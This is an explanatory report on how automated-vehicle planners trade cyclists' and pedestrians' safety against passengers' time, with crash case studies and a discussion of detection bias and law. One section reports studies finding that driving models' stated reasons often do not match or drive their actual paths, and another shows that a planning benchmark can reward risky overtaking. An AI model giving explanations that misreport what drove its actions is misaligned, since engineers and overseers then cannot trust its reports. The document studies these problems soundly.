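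Even the comparison with an average driver is hard to make fairly. Koopman and Widen imagine a new automated car that drives on empty city streets in good weather, and whose makers compare it with national figures that include twelve-year-old cars, snow and dangerous country roads. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile on the most dangerous type of road is about five times the rate on the safest, a difference as large as the safety margin that people in the study would tolerate.

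Deaths are also too rare to show quickly whether self-driving cars are safer than human drivers. Koopman and Widen put the American rate at about one death per 74 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would average about 2.7 deaths over the 200 million miles that Waymo's cars have driven. A fleet twice as safe would average about 1.35 but would still have a 15% chance of three or more. Less serious crashes are more common and provide evidence sooner, but how well they predict deaths is uncertain.

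A self-driving fleet can also have a good average safety record even if its driving system is dangerous. Koopman and Widen describe a fleet with 10% fewer deaths than human-driven cars, where the whole improvement comes from automatic emergency braking. These cars are more dangerous with the automated driver on than with a human at the wheel, but they still compare well with older cars that lack the braking system. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy.

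Koopman and Widen's strongest objection concerns who gets hurt. In one hypothetical case, automated cars halve the number of road deaths, but every person they harm is a child getting on or off a school bus. In another, pedestrian deaths fall by 90%, but all the remaining ones happen because cars roll through stop signs. Koopman and Widen think the public would reject both results despite the lives saved. They want automated cars to be safer than human drivers overall, without driving negligently or shifting risk onto vulnerable groups. The European Commission's expert group similarly recommended that automated cars should not increase the risk to any category of road user.

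These conditions would rule out some ways of trading a cyclist's safety for speed, but regulators' current tests focus on other situations. Suryana and colleagues explain that the UN's models of a competent and careful driver cover events such as another car cutting in or the vehicle ahead braking. Everyone benefits when the automated car handles these events well. But when it passes a cyclist, the passenger saves time while someone else faces extra danger, and the models give no figure for how much danger a careful driver would accept.

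## Driving systems that learn their objectives from data

Many developers train a planner on human driving, which reflects how much danger drivers accept when passing a cyclist, or on rewards in simulation, instead of writing out a full scoring formula. The trained network still produces or ranks trajectories, but its trade-off between the cyclist's risk and the passenger's time is spread over as many as billions of learned numbers, so an engineer can't simply look it up.

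### Copying human drivers

In imitation learning, engineers train a network to reproduce recorded human driving. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes an NVIDIA model that takes in two seconds of video and motion history and predicts about six seconds of driving. During the imitation stage, training adjusts the network to give a higher probability to the path the human driver took. The training formula has no term for risk or progress. If the recorded drivers usually leave cyclists 1.2 metres, the network learns to leave about the same distance.

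The ethical choice is then mostly which drivers and recordings to use. NVIDIA's annotators discard clips that show illegal or unsafe driving, so somebody has to decide whether a pass at 80 centimetres that ended without incident was unsafe. For the remaining clips, they label the driver's decision from a fixed list, which includes yielding, overtaking and "nudging" sideways to increase clearance, and write a short reason for it. The list distinguishes a nudge within the lane from one that crosses the line, but not a wide gap from a narrow one. People label or check about a tenth of the data, and a language model labels the rest.

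Drivers also differ in how they pass a cyclist. Suppose half of them leave 0.6 metres and half leave 1.4 metres. A network trained to minimise its squared error against the recordings will leave 1 metre, which no driver chose. If half pass and half wait, the average position may be right beside the cyclist. A network that learns the whole range of human paths and samples one avoids this averaging, but it will leave 0.6 metres on about half of its passes.

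### Tesla's argument for learning values

Tesla uses a single network that turns camera images and a few other inputs into steering and acceleration. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, argues in a post quoted in *Introduction: A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving* that "codifying human values is incredibly difficult" and that learning them from data is easier. According to Teslarati, a news site about Tesla, he wrote that robots trained on human data learn values "aligned with what humans value".

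Elluswamy's main example in the talk *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026) is a car approaching a puddle. The car can drive through the water or move into the oncoming lane, a choice he calls a "tiny trolley problem". A rule against driving through puddles would conflict with a rule against entering the oncoming lane, and the right answer depends on whether a car is coming and whether the road ahead is visible.

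The puddle example shows that context is hard to write down, but it shows less about values. Drivers speed and pass cyclists too closely, and a network that copies them will learn to do the same. In Wongpiromsarn's highway example, copying the typical driver means breaking the speed limit. The recordings also come only from the driver's side of the encounter. A close pass is evidence that the driver accepted some risk to the cyclist to save a few seconds, but not that the cyclist accepted it. Nearly all close passes end without a collision, so nothing in the recorded paths marks them as mistakes.

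Tesla selects which driving to learn from rather than simply copying the average driver. Elluswamy says its fleet could supply 500 years of driving every day, but most of it is boring, so the company picks out unusual events such as a fire engine crossing. In another of his examples, a human driver took over after a Tesla had driven rather close to a pedestrian. Engineers recreated the scene in a neural-network simulator and checked that a newer version of the software moved further away. The driver who objected and the engineers who agreed that the car had been too close set the standard here. This example supports Tesla's method better than a general appeal to human data does, but it also shows that people at the company still judge which human behaviour to copy.

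### Learning from rewards

In reinforcement learning, the software tries out actions, usually in simulation, and receives a numerical reward for the results. Designers write the formula for the reward, so it resembles the cost formula of an ordinary planner, but it shapes the network during training and the car doesn't have to calculate it on the road.

*Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, August 2025) describes a system trained in this way, with a separate penalty for risk. The reward gives points for moving forward and keeping to a target speed, and subtracts points for jerky motion. The system earns 25 points for arriving and loses 15 for leaving the road, 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, and 10 for hitting a vehicle.

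The risk cost comes in two versions. The ethical version combines the total-risk, equality and maximin rules from the Munich planner, while the selfish version counts only the automated car's own risk. Training then looks for the behaviour with the highest reward whose expected cost stays within a limit, η. It does this by maximising

reward − λ × (cost − η)

where λ is the price of risk. Training raises λ while the cost is above the limit and lowers it, to no less than zero, when the cost is below. The designers therefore set the limit, and the exchange rate between risk and progress comes out of the training. This limit applies to the cost added up over a drive and averaged over many drives. Unlike the Munich group's acceptable-risk limit, it doesn't cap the danger to one cyclist at one moment.

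Li and Okhrin trained their system for 1.5 million steps on 1,300 scenes from Waymo's public dataset of real traffic, and tested it on another 75. Dangerous moments were so rare that the system learned little from them at first, so the researchers replayed the most informative ones more often. The table gives the average risks under the strictest limit, 0.6. The standard system had no penalty for risk.

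| Training | Risk to others | Risk to the automated car |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical cost | 0.071 | 0.029 |
| Selfish cost | 0.099 | 0.041 |
| Standard | 0.398 | 0.082 |

The ethical system reduced the risk to others by 82% compared with the standard system, and the selfish system reduced it by 75%. As in the Munich simulations, most of the benefit came from counting risk at all. The difference between the two systems was 0.028, smaller than the standard deviation of either one's results, which was at least 0.07. Under the loosest limit, the selfish system was safer for the car itself than the ethical one.

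The training method mattered too. Without the extra replay of informative moments, the risk to others under the same limit was 0.165 with the ethical cost and 0.154 with the selfish cost. Including other people's safety in the objective therefore does not guarantee that a car will protect them better than a selfish one would.

One test scene closely resembles the passing example, but with dense oncoming traffic. The standard system tried to overtake through a small gap, while the full ethical system stayed behind.

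Li and Okhrin say they treat all road users equally, and their risk cost gives no extra weight to pedestrians or cyclists. The reward differs slightly between road users, since hitting a cyclist scores 40 points less than arriving safely and hitting a car scores 35 less. A more serious inequality comes from the risk calculation, which sets the chance of a collision to zero unless the outlines of the two road users would overlap on their predicted paths. A planned gap of 20 centimetres therefore counts as no risk, which hurts cyclists most.

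NVIDIA also adds reinforcement learning after imitation. *Alpamayo-R1* describes three rewards, for giving good reasons, for following a path that matches those reasons, and for the quality of the path. The third reward compares the path with a human expert's and penalises jerky motion and collisions. The collision penalty depends only on whether a collision occurs, so hitting a parked van counts the same as hitting a cyclist.

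### What a planning score rewards

Researchers often judge learned planners with NAVSIM, a public benchmark that tests a short trajectory in recorded traffic. *PlanWAM* (2026) gives the formula for its first version:

score = NC × DAC × (5 × TTC + 5 × EP + 2 × C) ÷ 12

| Term | What it measures | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| NC | Collisions judged to be the car's fault | 0 for hitting a road user, 0.5 for a static object, otherwise 1 |
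| DAC | Staying within the drivable area | Multiplies the score |
| TTC | Whether the car would cause a collision within a second at its current speed and heading | 5 of 12 points |
| EP | Progress along the route | 5 of 12 points |
| C | Comfort, such as limits on acceleration | 2 of 12 points |

*Driving on Registers* explains that a zero in a multiplied term makes the whole score zero, while the planner can trade the added terms against each other. NC and DAC therefore work much like constraints, and the other three terms like a weighted sum.

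The treatment of fault has a sensible purpose, since the other road users in this version follow their recorded paths (*MORE*, 2026) and can run into the car, as they could in the Munich simulations. For example, *iPad* (2025) notes that NAVSIM ignores collisions that happen while the car is standing still.

But the rule for side collisions is troubling in the passing scene. According to *FlowR2A* (2026), a side collision is the car's fault only if the car is in more than one lane or outside the drivable area. If the cyclist wobbles into the car's side, the planner loses nothing under NC if the car stayed within its lane, but scores zero if the car had moved partly across the centre line to give the cyclist room. The time-to-collision term uses the same fault rules. It also ignores how narrow a gap is, as long as the car isn't heading for contact within a second, and no term measures how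 badly anyone would be hurt.

Progress makes up 5 of the 12 points (42%) in the weighted part of the NAVSIM score. It is measured against a reference planner, which estimates how far a car could safely go. Suppose the reference planner covers 40 metres in four seconds. A car that passes the cyclist closely also covers 40 metres and scores 1. A car that waits behind covers 16 metres, so its progress is 0.4 and its score is 9 ÷ 12, or 0.75. A planner that maximised its expected score would pass even with a 24% chance of an at-fault collision, which scores 0, because passing would still have an expected score of 0.76. If the reference planner would also have waited, waiting would not lower the score, so the result depends heavily on how cautious the reference planner is.

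The second version adds multiplied terms for driving direction and traffic lights, and more terms for comfort and lane-keeping. With the weights in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026), progress falls to 5 of 16 points, but the break-even chance of a collision in the same example is still about 19%. This version also gives the planner full marks on any term where the recorded human driver scored zero. This is fair when the driver had no lawful option, but it also means the planner isn't penalised for repeating a driver's carelessness.

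Developers use the benchmark's score to train planners as well as to rank them. *iPad* calculates it for each proposed trajectory so that the network can learn which proposals score well. The benchmark's choices about fault and progress can then become part of the planner's objective.

### How companies check learned planners

Waymo trains its planner in a simulator with rewards and penalties, and uses another AI system, the Critic, to judge the results. The Critic looks for unsafe or illegal driving, uncomfortable braking, and turns that don't progress smoothly. When it flags poor driving on real roads, Waymo generates better alternatives and uses them as training data. The company tests the new version in simulation before releasing it. Waymo says its driverless mileage now far exceeds its human driving data, so the planner learns increasingly from corrected versions of its own behaviour.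 The most important values are therefore those built into the Critic and those of the people who tune it. Waymo's account doesn't give the size of any reward, so outsiders can't work out how much weight the training gives to a second of delay.

On the road, Waymo also relies on its validation layer. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's head of onboard software, says in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best AI models "still hallucinate". According to Converge Digest, NVIDIA also runs a classical safety system in parallel with its end-to-end software. As with RSS, the planner still has to choose among the actions such a layer allows.

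Tesla's Elluswamy relies more on testing before release and on examining the network. His team can have the same network produce a three-dimensional picture of the car's surroundings, or give its reasons in words, to help engineers trace a failure. The British company Wayve adopted the end-to-end approach before Tesla did. Its chief executive, Alex Kendall, told Fortune (2025) that Tesla's change to a similar approach in 2023 was "gratifying". That is evidence that the approach has spread, but it doesn't show which driving Wayve rewards.

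### Whether stated reasons guide the car

Vision-language-action models take in camera images and produce both text and a trajectory. Before slowing down, such a model may write that a pedestrian is entering the crossing. NVIDIA says this text gives "insights into why a driving decision was made" and uses it in its safety checks. If the text does give the reasons for a decision, an engineer could tell from it whether the car slowed for a cyclist or for the van behind her.

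A model can produce a sensible reason and a sensible path without using the reason to choose the path. In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) trained several versions of a driving model. One that used images and wrote out its reasoning scored 92.4 out of 100 in simulated driving. Another, which received only the car's motion and route and gave no reasons, scored 92.5. When the researchers replaced the first model's decision with an incompatible one from a different scene, it still scored 92.2. The second model's success without images also shows how easy these short tests are, since carrying on as before is usually right over three seconds.

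Manalu, Wazir and colleagues tested four models in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026). They edited each model's stated reasons, for instance changing "nudge left" to "nudge right", and measured how far the path moved. To allow for sensitivity to wording, they subtracted the movement caused by a paraphrase. For comparison, they blanked out the cameras. In NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5, which reacted most to changes in meaning, the largest effect was 19% of the effect of blanking out the cameras. Two other models, AutoVLA and ORION, generally reacted more when the researchers deleted the text or replaced it with dots than when they changed its meaning.

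In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a much stronger effect in Alpamayo 1.5. When they kept inserting text about a car ahead on an empty simulated road, the model travelled 20 metres less in 5.9 seconds than it otherwise would have. ORION's written intentions matched its driving better, but this had little to do with the meaning of its text. A passage that made ORION slow down had the same effect with its words shuffled, and repeating the single word "depicts" had an even stronger effect.

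The two studies broadly agree about which model uses its text, but not about how much. Nguyen and colleagues tested Alpamayo in a simulator whose images differ from those it learned from. They suspect that this weakened its vision and made it rely more on the text, so they treat their figures as upper limits. They also found a weaker effect in an earlier Alpamayo model. The newer model had extra reinforcement learning to align its words with its actions, which may have strengthened the effect, but it also had more data and a stronger language model.

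Text that influences a path can still describe it inaccurately. Manalu and colleagues found that Alpamayo 1.5's path ended on the side given in its text in only 71 of 155 scenes, compared with 187 of 202 for AutoVLA. But they judged direction by where the path ended, and on a road that bends left, a car can nudge right within its lane and still finish to the left of where it started. The figure for Alpamayo may therefore be too low.

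In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) checked by hand whether Alpamayo 1.5's stated reasons matched its paths, taking the scene into account. Of 150 reasons, 50 were unreliable, usually because they referred to something the images didn't support. Among the 100 reliable ones, 26 didn't match the path. Seven of those 26 paths were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched. A mismatch is therefore a useful warning of an unsafe path, whether or not the words caused the path. But the reasons were least reliable for the manoeuvres the passing scene would need, with only 3 of 10 reliable for accelerating to overtake and 16 of 42 for changing lanes. Yu and colleagues chose the scenes for variety, so these aren't error rates for ordinary driving.

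In *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026), 13 models answered questions about which things in a scene affected the car and what would happen if those things changed. The best got 70.6% right and four did worse than guessing. Models that answered well were no more likely to predict accurate paths when the scene changed.

These tests used research models. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA unveils Alpamayo family to advance safe, reasoning-based autonomous driving* says developers are meant to use Alpamayo to train smaller models for cars, not to run it in the cars. Waymo says its language model is too slow for real-time control and instead gives the planner "hints", for example about a police officer's hand signals. The experiments therefore can't show how closely any commercial car follows its stated reasons, but they do show that developers need to test this before they use a written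 reason as evidence of why a car moved.

### What people still decide in advance

Designers of a learned planner choose the recordings, rewards, limits and tests before the car drives, and a company decides when a new version is safe enough to release. The planner's objective is therefore still partly predetermined. But nobody has to decide that the car should leave a 1.1-metre gap beside a cyclist at 40 km/h. That gap may result from thousands of drivers' habits, a reward for progress and how that network's training went.

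To make a hand-written planner leave a larger gap, an engineer can change a weight or add a constraint. With a learned planner, the engineer may have to change the data or the reward, train it again and check that nothing else got worse. A tester could still measure the trade-off from outside by simulating the same pass many times, narrowing the gap or lengthening the delay, and recording where the car switches from waiting to overtaking. This would show roughly the trade-off between the cyclist's risk and seconds of the passenger's time, even if no one at the company had chosen it.

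## What the vehicle detects and records about people

A planner can only take account of the information it receives about each person, whether engineers wrote its objective or training produced it. In most systems, this information comes from a scene model, a constantly updated list of what the software has detected around the car. The car's cameras usually record much more than the list contains, and details missing from the list mattered in two well-known crashes.

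### What the scene model contains

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents, described one such model after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018. The software put every object into one of four classes: vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other". It calculated each object's position, heading and speed, and stored its earlier positions as its tracking history. It then assigned most objects a goal, such as following a lane, and predicted several possible paths.

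Current systems differ in detail, but an entry for the cyclist in the passing scene might look like this, with invented values:

| Information | Entry | What the planner uses it for |
|---|---|---|
| Class | Cyclist | Choosing how to predict movement and injury |
| Position and size | 18 m ahead, 1.8 m long, 0.6 m wide | Measuring the gap |
| Speed and heading | 15 km/h, same direction as the car | Predicting the next few seconds |
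| Tracking history | Positions over the last two seconds | Detecting a drift or a turn |
| Predicted paths | 85% straight on, 15% swinging out | Calculating the collision probability |
| Pose or gesture, in some systems | Left arm out | Adjusting the predicted paths |

The entry usually leaves out the cyclist's age and any disability. It has no field for whether she is frightened, where she is going and why, or whether the child riding ahead of her is her son. It also doesn't normally include what she knows about the car, such as whether she has heard it coming or realises that nobody is driving it.

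Many facts about people affect how they move. A parent may follow a child into the road without looking, and a deaf cyclist won't react to the sound of tyres behind her. Software could estimate some of these facts from images. A network that works directly from camera images may respond to a child's height or a white cane without a separate category for either, but an engineer would have to test whether it does. Sensors cannot detect some other facts, such as the reason for someone's journey.

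### How a missing category changes the risk

A wrong or missing category can change a person's calculated risk before the planner applies any rule for sharing risk. In the earlier example, a car hit a cyclist at a relative speed of 35 km/h, and the harm formula gave 0.16. If the software had classed the cyclist as a 1,500 kg car, her calculated change of speed would have been 19 km/h instead of 33, and the harm would have been about 0.04. Her calculated risk would have been almost three-quarters lower, although the actual danger was the same.

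The collision probability can be wrong in the same way. Suppose the software has a single class for pedestrians, was trained mostly on data about adults, and gives anyone standing on the pavement a 1-in-10,000 chance of running into the road in the next few seconds. For a seven-year-old outside a school, the true chance might be 1 in 1,000. The child's calculated risk is then a tenth of the real one, so a planner designed to weigh everyone's risk equally will in practice give the child's risk a tenth of the weight it should have. The planner may also accept a trajectory that would exceed the acceptable-risk limit if the child's risk were calculated correctly.

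Uber's software treated objects it classed as "other" as stationary, and counted them as possible obstacles only if they were directly in the car's path. If a person in that class was walking towards the path, the software calculated a zero chance of hitting them.

### Tempe, Arizona, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe. An Uber test car, a modified Volvo with a human operator at the wheel, was approaching at about 44 mph. The car's sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before it hit her. The NTSB used the car's data to work out how the software classified her from then on.

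| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
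| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

Herzberg was walking across the road the whole time. Two or three consecutive positions would have been enough to calculate her direction, but the software discarded an object's tracking history whenever it changed the object's class. After each change, it treated her as a new object and usually predicted that she would stay where she was.

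Keeping the history wouldn't have solved the whole problem. When the class stayed the same for a moment, as it did 3.9 seconds before the crash, the software had some history to use. But it assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would travel along that lane, so it predicted that she would move parallel to the car.

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian because, according to the NTSB, she was crossing away from a crosswalk and the design did not allow for jaywalking. The software could assign the goal of crossing to pedestrians near a crosswalk. It assigned no goal to pedestrians elsewhere, but could still use their speed and direction to predict a crossing, provided it kept classifying them as pedestrians.

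The assumption that people cross only at crosswalks suited this road poorly. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet from where Herzberg crossed. Signs told pedestrians to use it, but brickwork in the central reservation looked like a footpath leading to the place where she crossed. The city later replaced the bricks with rocks. Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times.

The car had enough time to stop 2.6 seconds before the crash, when it was about 50 metres from the point of impact, based on its recorded speeds. Uber limited how hard its software could brake and how quickly it could increase the braking, but within those limits the car needed about 42 metres to stop, ignoring any computing delay. When the software predicted a collision, 1.2 seconds before impact, it was too late to stop within the limits.

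Uber's design then made the result worse. To avoid braking hard for false alarms, the software delayed its response for one second while it checked the danger and waited for the operator to act. The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before impact. The software calculated that it still couldn't prevent the collision, so it sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and she died at the scene.

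Volvo's own emergency braking system was switched off, partly because its radar might have interfered with Uber's. Volvo simulated how the system would have responded to 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so its results may be too favourable. Still, the factory system was designed to detect pedestrians and brake for them, and it didn't need to predict where a bicycle would go over the next several seconds.

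After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its classification changed, and to brake as hard as its limits allowed even when it could only soften a collision. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told investigators that the new software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

The car had no sensor or system failures that night. Nolte and colleagues explain that ISO 21448, a safety standard for automated vehicles, covers dangers that arise without such failures. It distinguishes gaps in a system's specification from limits on its performance. Leaving out people who cross mid-block was a gap in the specification. The constantly changing classifications were a limit on performance, and the rule about discarding history made them much more dangerous.

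### San Francisco, 2023

Five years later, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her while pulling over. Cruise (2024) published a reconstruction by Exponent, an engineering firm it had hired. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, the engineer Philip Koopman (2024) pieces together a fuller timeline from the same material and is more critical of the car than Exponent is.

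On 2 October 2023, the Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side from a traffic light. A woman was crossing ahead of them against the pedestrian signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking and threw her into the path of the Cruise car.

The Cruise car correctly classified and tracked both the woman and the Nissan until the Nissan hit her. Almost two seconds before the impact, the paths it predicted for them were consistent with a collision. But the software didn't account for collisions between other road users, so it didn't plan for a person landing in the car's lane.

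After the first collision, the software tracked the woman only intermittently. It last classified her correctly as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before the Cruise car hit her. The car then braked for something unidentified in the road, but it had slowed only from 19.1 to 18.6 mph when it hit her.

Exponent concluded that the Cruise car might not have been able to avoid the pedestrian even if it had reacted to the Nissan hitting her, and that a reasonable human driver probably couldn't have. Koopman cites a calculation in Exponent's own report that braking as soon as she entered the lane would have prevented contact. She was then 21.5 feet ahead, and the car was going 18.4 mph. To stop in that distance, the car would have to decelerate at about 5 m/s² if it braked immediately, or 7 m/s² after a 0.2-second delay, which is hard braking but possible on a dry road. After a 0.4-second delay, it would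 need more than 10 m/s², which is beyond most cars. Braking would therefore have prevented contact only if the car reacted very quickly, though Koopman notes that developers often cite fast reactions as an advantage of automated cars.

The dragging is easier to explain. The woman was directly in front of the car, but the collision software's lidar sensors could detect only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The software therefore recorded a side collision, for which its programmed response was to pull over into the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. The car was already in that lane, but its map labelled the lane's edge wrongly, so the software didn't treat the position as a place to stop.

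The car stood still for less than a tenth of a second, then moved off again to reach a minimal risk condition, dragging the woman about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. Its wheels began to slip because her body resisted the movement. The software treated the slipping as a fault and stopped the car. Koopman notes that the car could otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

Misclassification caused the worst error in Tempe, but not in the Cruise collision. Exponent ruled out the intermittent classification as a cause of the dragging because, after a collision, Cruise's software treated everything that wasn't a motor vehicle as a vulnerable road user, including objects it couldn't identify. The software had wrong information about where the person was, and it couldn't represent that she might be under the car.

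One of the car's side cameras recorded her feet and lower legs from the collision until the final stop, so anyone watching the recording afterwards could see what had happened. The software briefly detected the legs but didn't classify or track them, and the planner worked from a scene model that no longer included her.

Koopman argues that a car should keep accounting for a person who has just been hit a few feet away, even if its tracking fails. He thinks the car should at least have waited for a remote operator's permission before moving. Cruise's remote staff connected within about five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over. Exponent also accepts that an alert human driver would have known the car had hit something and would have stopped to investigate.

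In November 2023, Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles because of a defect. According to Cruise's description, quoted by the federal road-safety regulator NHTSA, a car could try to pull over after a collision when it should have stayed still, for instance after hitting a pedestrian low on the ground.

### School buses and children

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo car drove around a stopped bus while students were getting off.

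Waymo traced some of these incidents to a feature meant to keep its cars from holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). A software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. Some cars then stopped correctly for a school bus, calculated that they might be in its way, and drove on while its lights were still flashing. The software had detected the bus but treated it as waiting for the car to move, when it was waiting for children.

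Between 5 and 17 November 2025, Waymo updated the software on all 3,067 affected vehicles so that staying still for a school bus took priority over getting out of another vehicle's way. The company reported 12 traffic citations but no collisions linked to the fault.

The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on another incident, in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students. It sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car, which had behaved correctly until then, drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

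Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report from November, states that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo finished installing the update. In one of 19 violations that Austin's school district documented, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. NHTSA is examining whether the update was adequate. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has had no citations since March, in a reply quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Both statements can be true if most of the later incidents happened between November and March, but NHTSA has kept the total number confidential.

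On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who ran across the road from behind a double-parked SUV near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo reported minor injuries. NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough, given that it was near a school at drop-off time, with other children and a crossing guard nearby.

A scene model that lists only detected objects omits a child hidden behind an SUV. A careful driver slows down anyway, because double-parked cars outside a school in the morning make a running child more likely. Planning software can allow for people who might be hidden, but the designer has to decide how likely such a person is and how much the time of day and a nearby school should raise that likelihood. NHTSA's opening notice doesn't establish whether Waymo's car allowed enough for this risk.

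Self-driving cars also have trouble with gestures. According to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles in November 2026 over two problems, one of which was that cars did not stay stopped when police officers signalled them to. An officer in the road is easy to detect as a pedestrian, but a scene model that records only the body's position and speed leaves out the hand signal.

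### Who gets detected less often

The scene model can only include people the vehicle has detected, and detectors don't work equally well for everyone. For *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2024), Xinyue Li, Zhenpeng Chen and colleagues labelled the people in real street images by apparent age, gender and skin tone, then tested eight pedestrian detectors on the images. They report that the detectors missed children about 20 percentage points more often than adults. An earlier version also reported a gap of about 7.5 points between people with lighter and darker skin, but the later version treats age as the main problem.

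Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern had found a smaller gap by skin tone in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (2019). The detectors they tested were about five percentage points less accurate for darker-skinned pedestrians, and neither time of day nor people being partly hidden explained the difference.

These studies tested research detectors on single camera images, so the gaps don't measure differences in how often real cars hit people. A car receives many images a second and may also have lidar and radar, which don't depend on skin tone in the way a camera does. But misses in successive images aren't independent, because a child who is small and poorly lit in one image will probably be hard to detect in the next. If they were independent, a detector that missed her in 40% of images would miss her in ten images in a row only about once in 10,000 times, so the real rate is probably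 higher.

Even a short delay in detecting a person can cause a collision. Suppose a child steps out 12 metres ahead of a car travelling at 40 km/h, which takes 0.2 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s². If the software detects her at once, the car stops about a metre short. If detection takes half a second longer, the car hits her at about 29 km/h. Even a planner with perfectly fair objectives would not prevent this, because it cannot account for a child the software has not yet detected.

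There is less evidence about people who use mobility aids. Jutta Treviranus, a Canadian specialist in inclusive design, has described testing early models for automated vehicles with a friend who moves her wheelchair backwards by pushing with her feet. The models predicted she would move out of the way and chose to drive on. After training on more examples of wheelchair users, they made the same mistake with greater confidence, because most wheelchairs move in the direction their users are facing. This anecdote covers only a few models and gives no error rate, but it suggests that adding a "wheelchair user" class could make predictions worse for someone who moves unusually, unless the software gives more weight to her actual movement than to the label.

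### Information a car should not use

A car should not necessarily collect as much information about people as it can. In *Ethical Machine Decisions and the Input-Selection Problem* (2021), the philosopher Björn Lundgren argues that choosing which facts to gather is already a moral decision. Discussions of machine ethics often take the facts of a case as given and ask what the machine should do with them. But designers also have to settle what a machine ought to do given its technical limits, how much uncertainty is acceptable, and what they may give up to reduce it.

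A car could predict a pedestrian's movements better if it could identify her and look up her age and medical history, but that would require surveillance of everyone on the street, most of whom never agreed to it. Analysing each image for longer might also improve the prediction, but the car would keep moving in the meantime. More accurate information isn't always worth the loss of privacy or the delay, and Lundgren argues that somebody has to decide how much of either to accept.

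German law already prohibits one use of information about people. In 2017, the German ethics commission said that in unavoidable accidents "any distinction based on personal features", such as age, gender or physical or mental constitution, is strictly prohibited. Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving made this a technical requirement. When a car can avoid endangering some people's lives only by endangering others', its accident-avoidance system must provide for "keine weitere Gewichtung anhand persönlicher Merkmale", or no further weighting by personal characteristics. The law says "further" because it has already ranked human life above other interests, such as property.

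EU Regulation 2022/1426 similarly requires that, in the same kind of situation, the driving system "shall not provide for any weighting on the basis of personal characteristics of humans".

Both provisions concern a choice between lives, so the ban is aimed at using age to decide whom to spare, such as by swerving towards an old man to avoid a child. Neither provision forbids software from detecting that a pedestrian is a child. A car needs that information to predict what may happen and avoid a crash, for example by slowing down outside a school because children may run out.

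Including age in the harm estimate can change which person the car puts at risk. Suppose a car must steer towards one of two pedestrians and has the same chance of hitting either. The same impact would give an 80-year-old a harm of 0.5 and a 30-year-old a harm of 0.2. If the model includes age, a planner that minimises total risk will steer towards the younger person because of the age difference, even though nobody programmed it to value older lives more. Leaving age out, as the Munich planner does, avoids this, but the car may then pass the 80-year-old at a speed that is much more dangerous for her than the calculation suggests.

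One way to avoid the problem is to use a frail person's injury curve for every pedestrian. The car would then slow down enough for the 80-year-old without estimating anyone's age, and it would have no reason to steer towards the 30-year-old. The drawback is that it would drive more slowly near people on foot. It would also give pedestrians' risk somewhat more weight relative to that of people in cars. Designers can treat children similarly by making the car more cautious around schools at certain hours, whoever is on the pavement.

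A general allowance won't work for every characteristic, because it can't predict how a particular wheelchair or white cane user will move. For those cases, a designer could let the software use a personal characteristic only when doing so makes the car more careful and doesn't move danger onto someone else. The software could then usually brake earlier for a blind pedestrian, but it couldn't swerve away from her towards another person. Braking can still endanger a driver behind, but this rule would exclude most uses that the German and EU provisions are meant to prevent.

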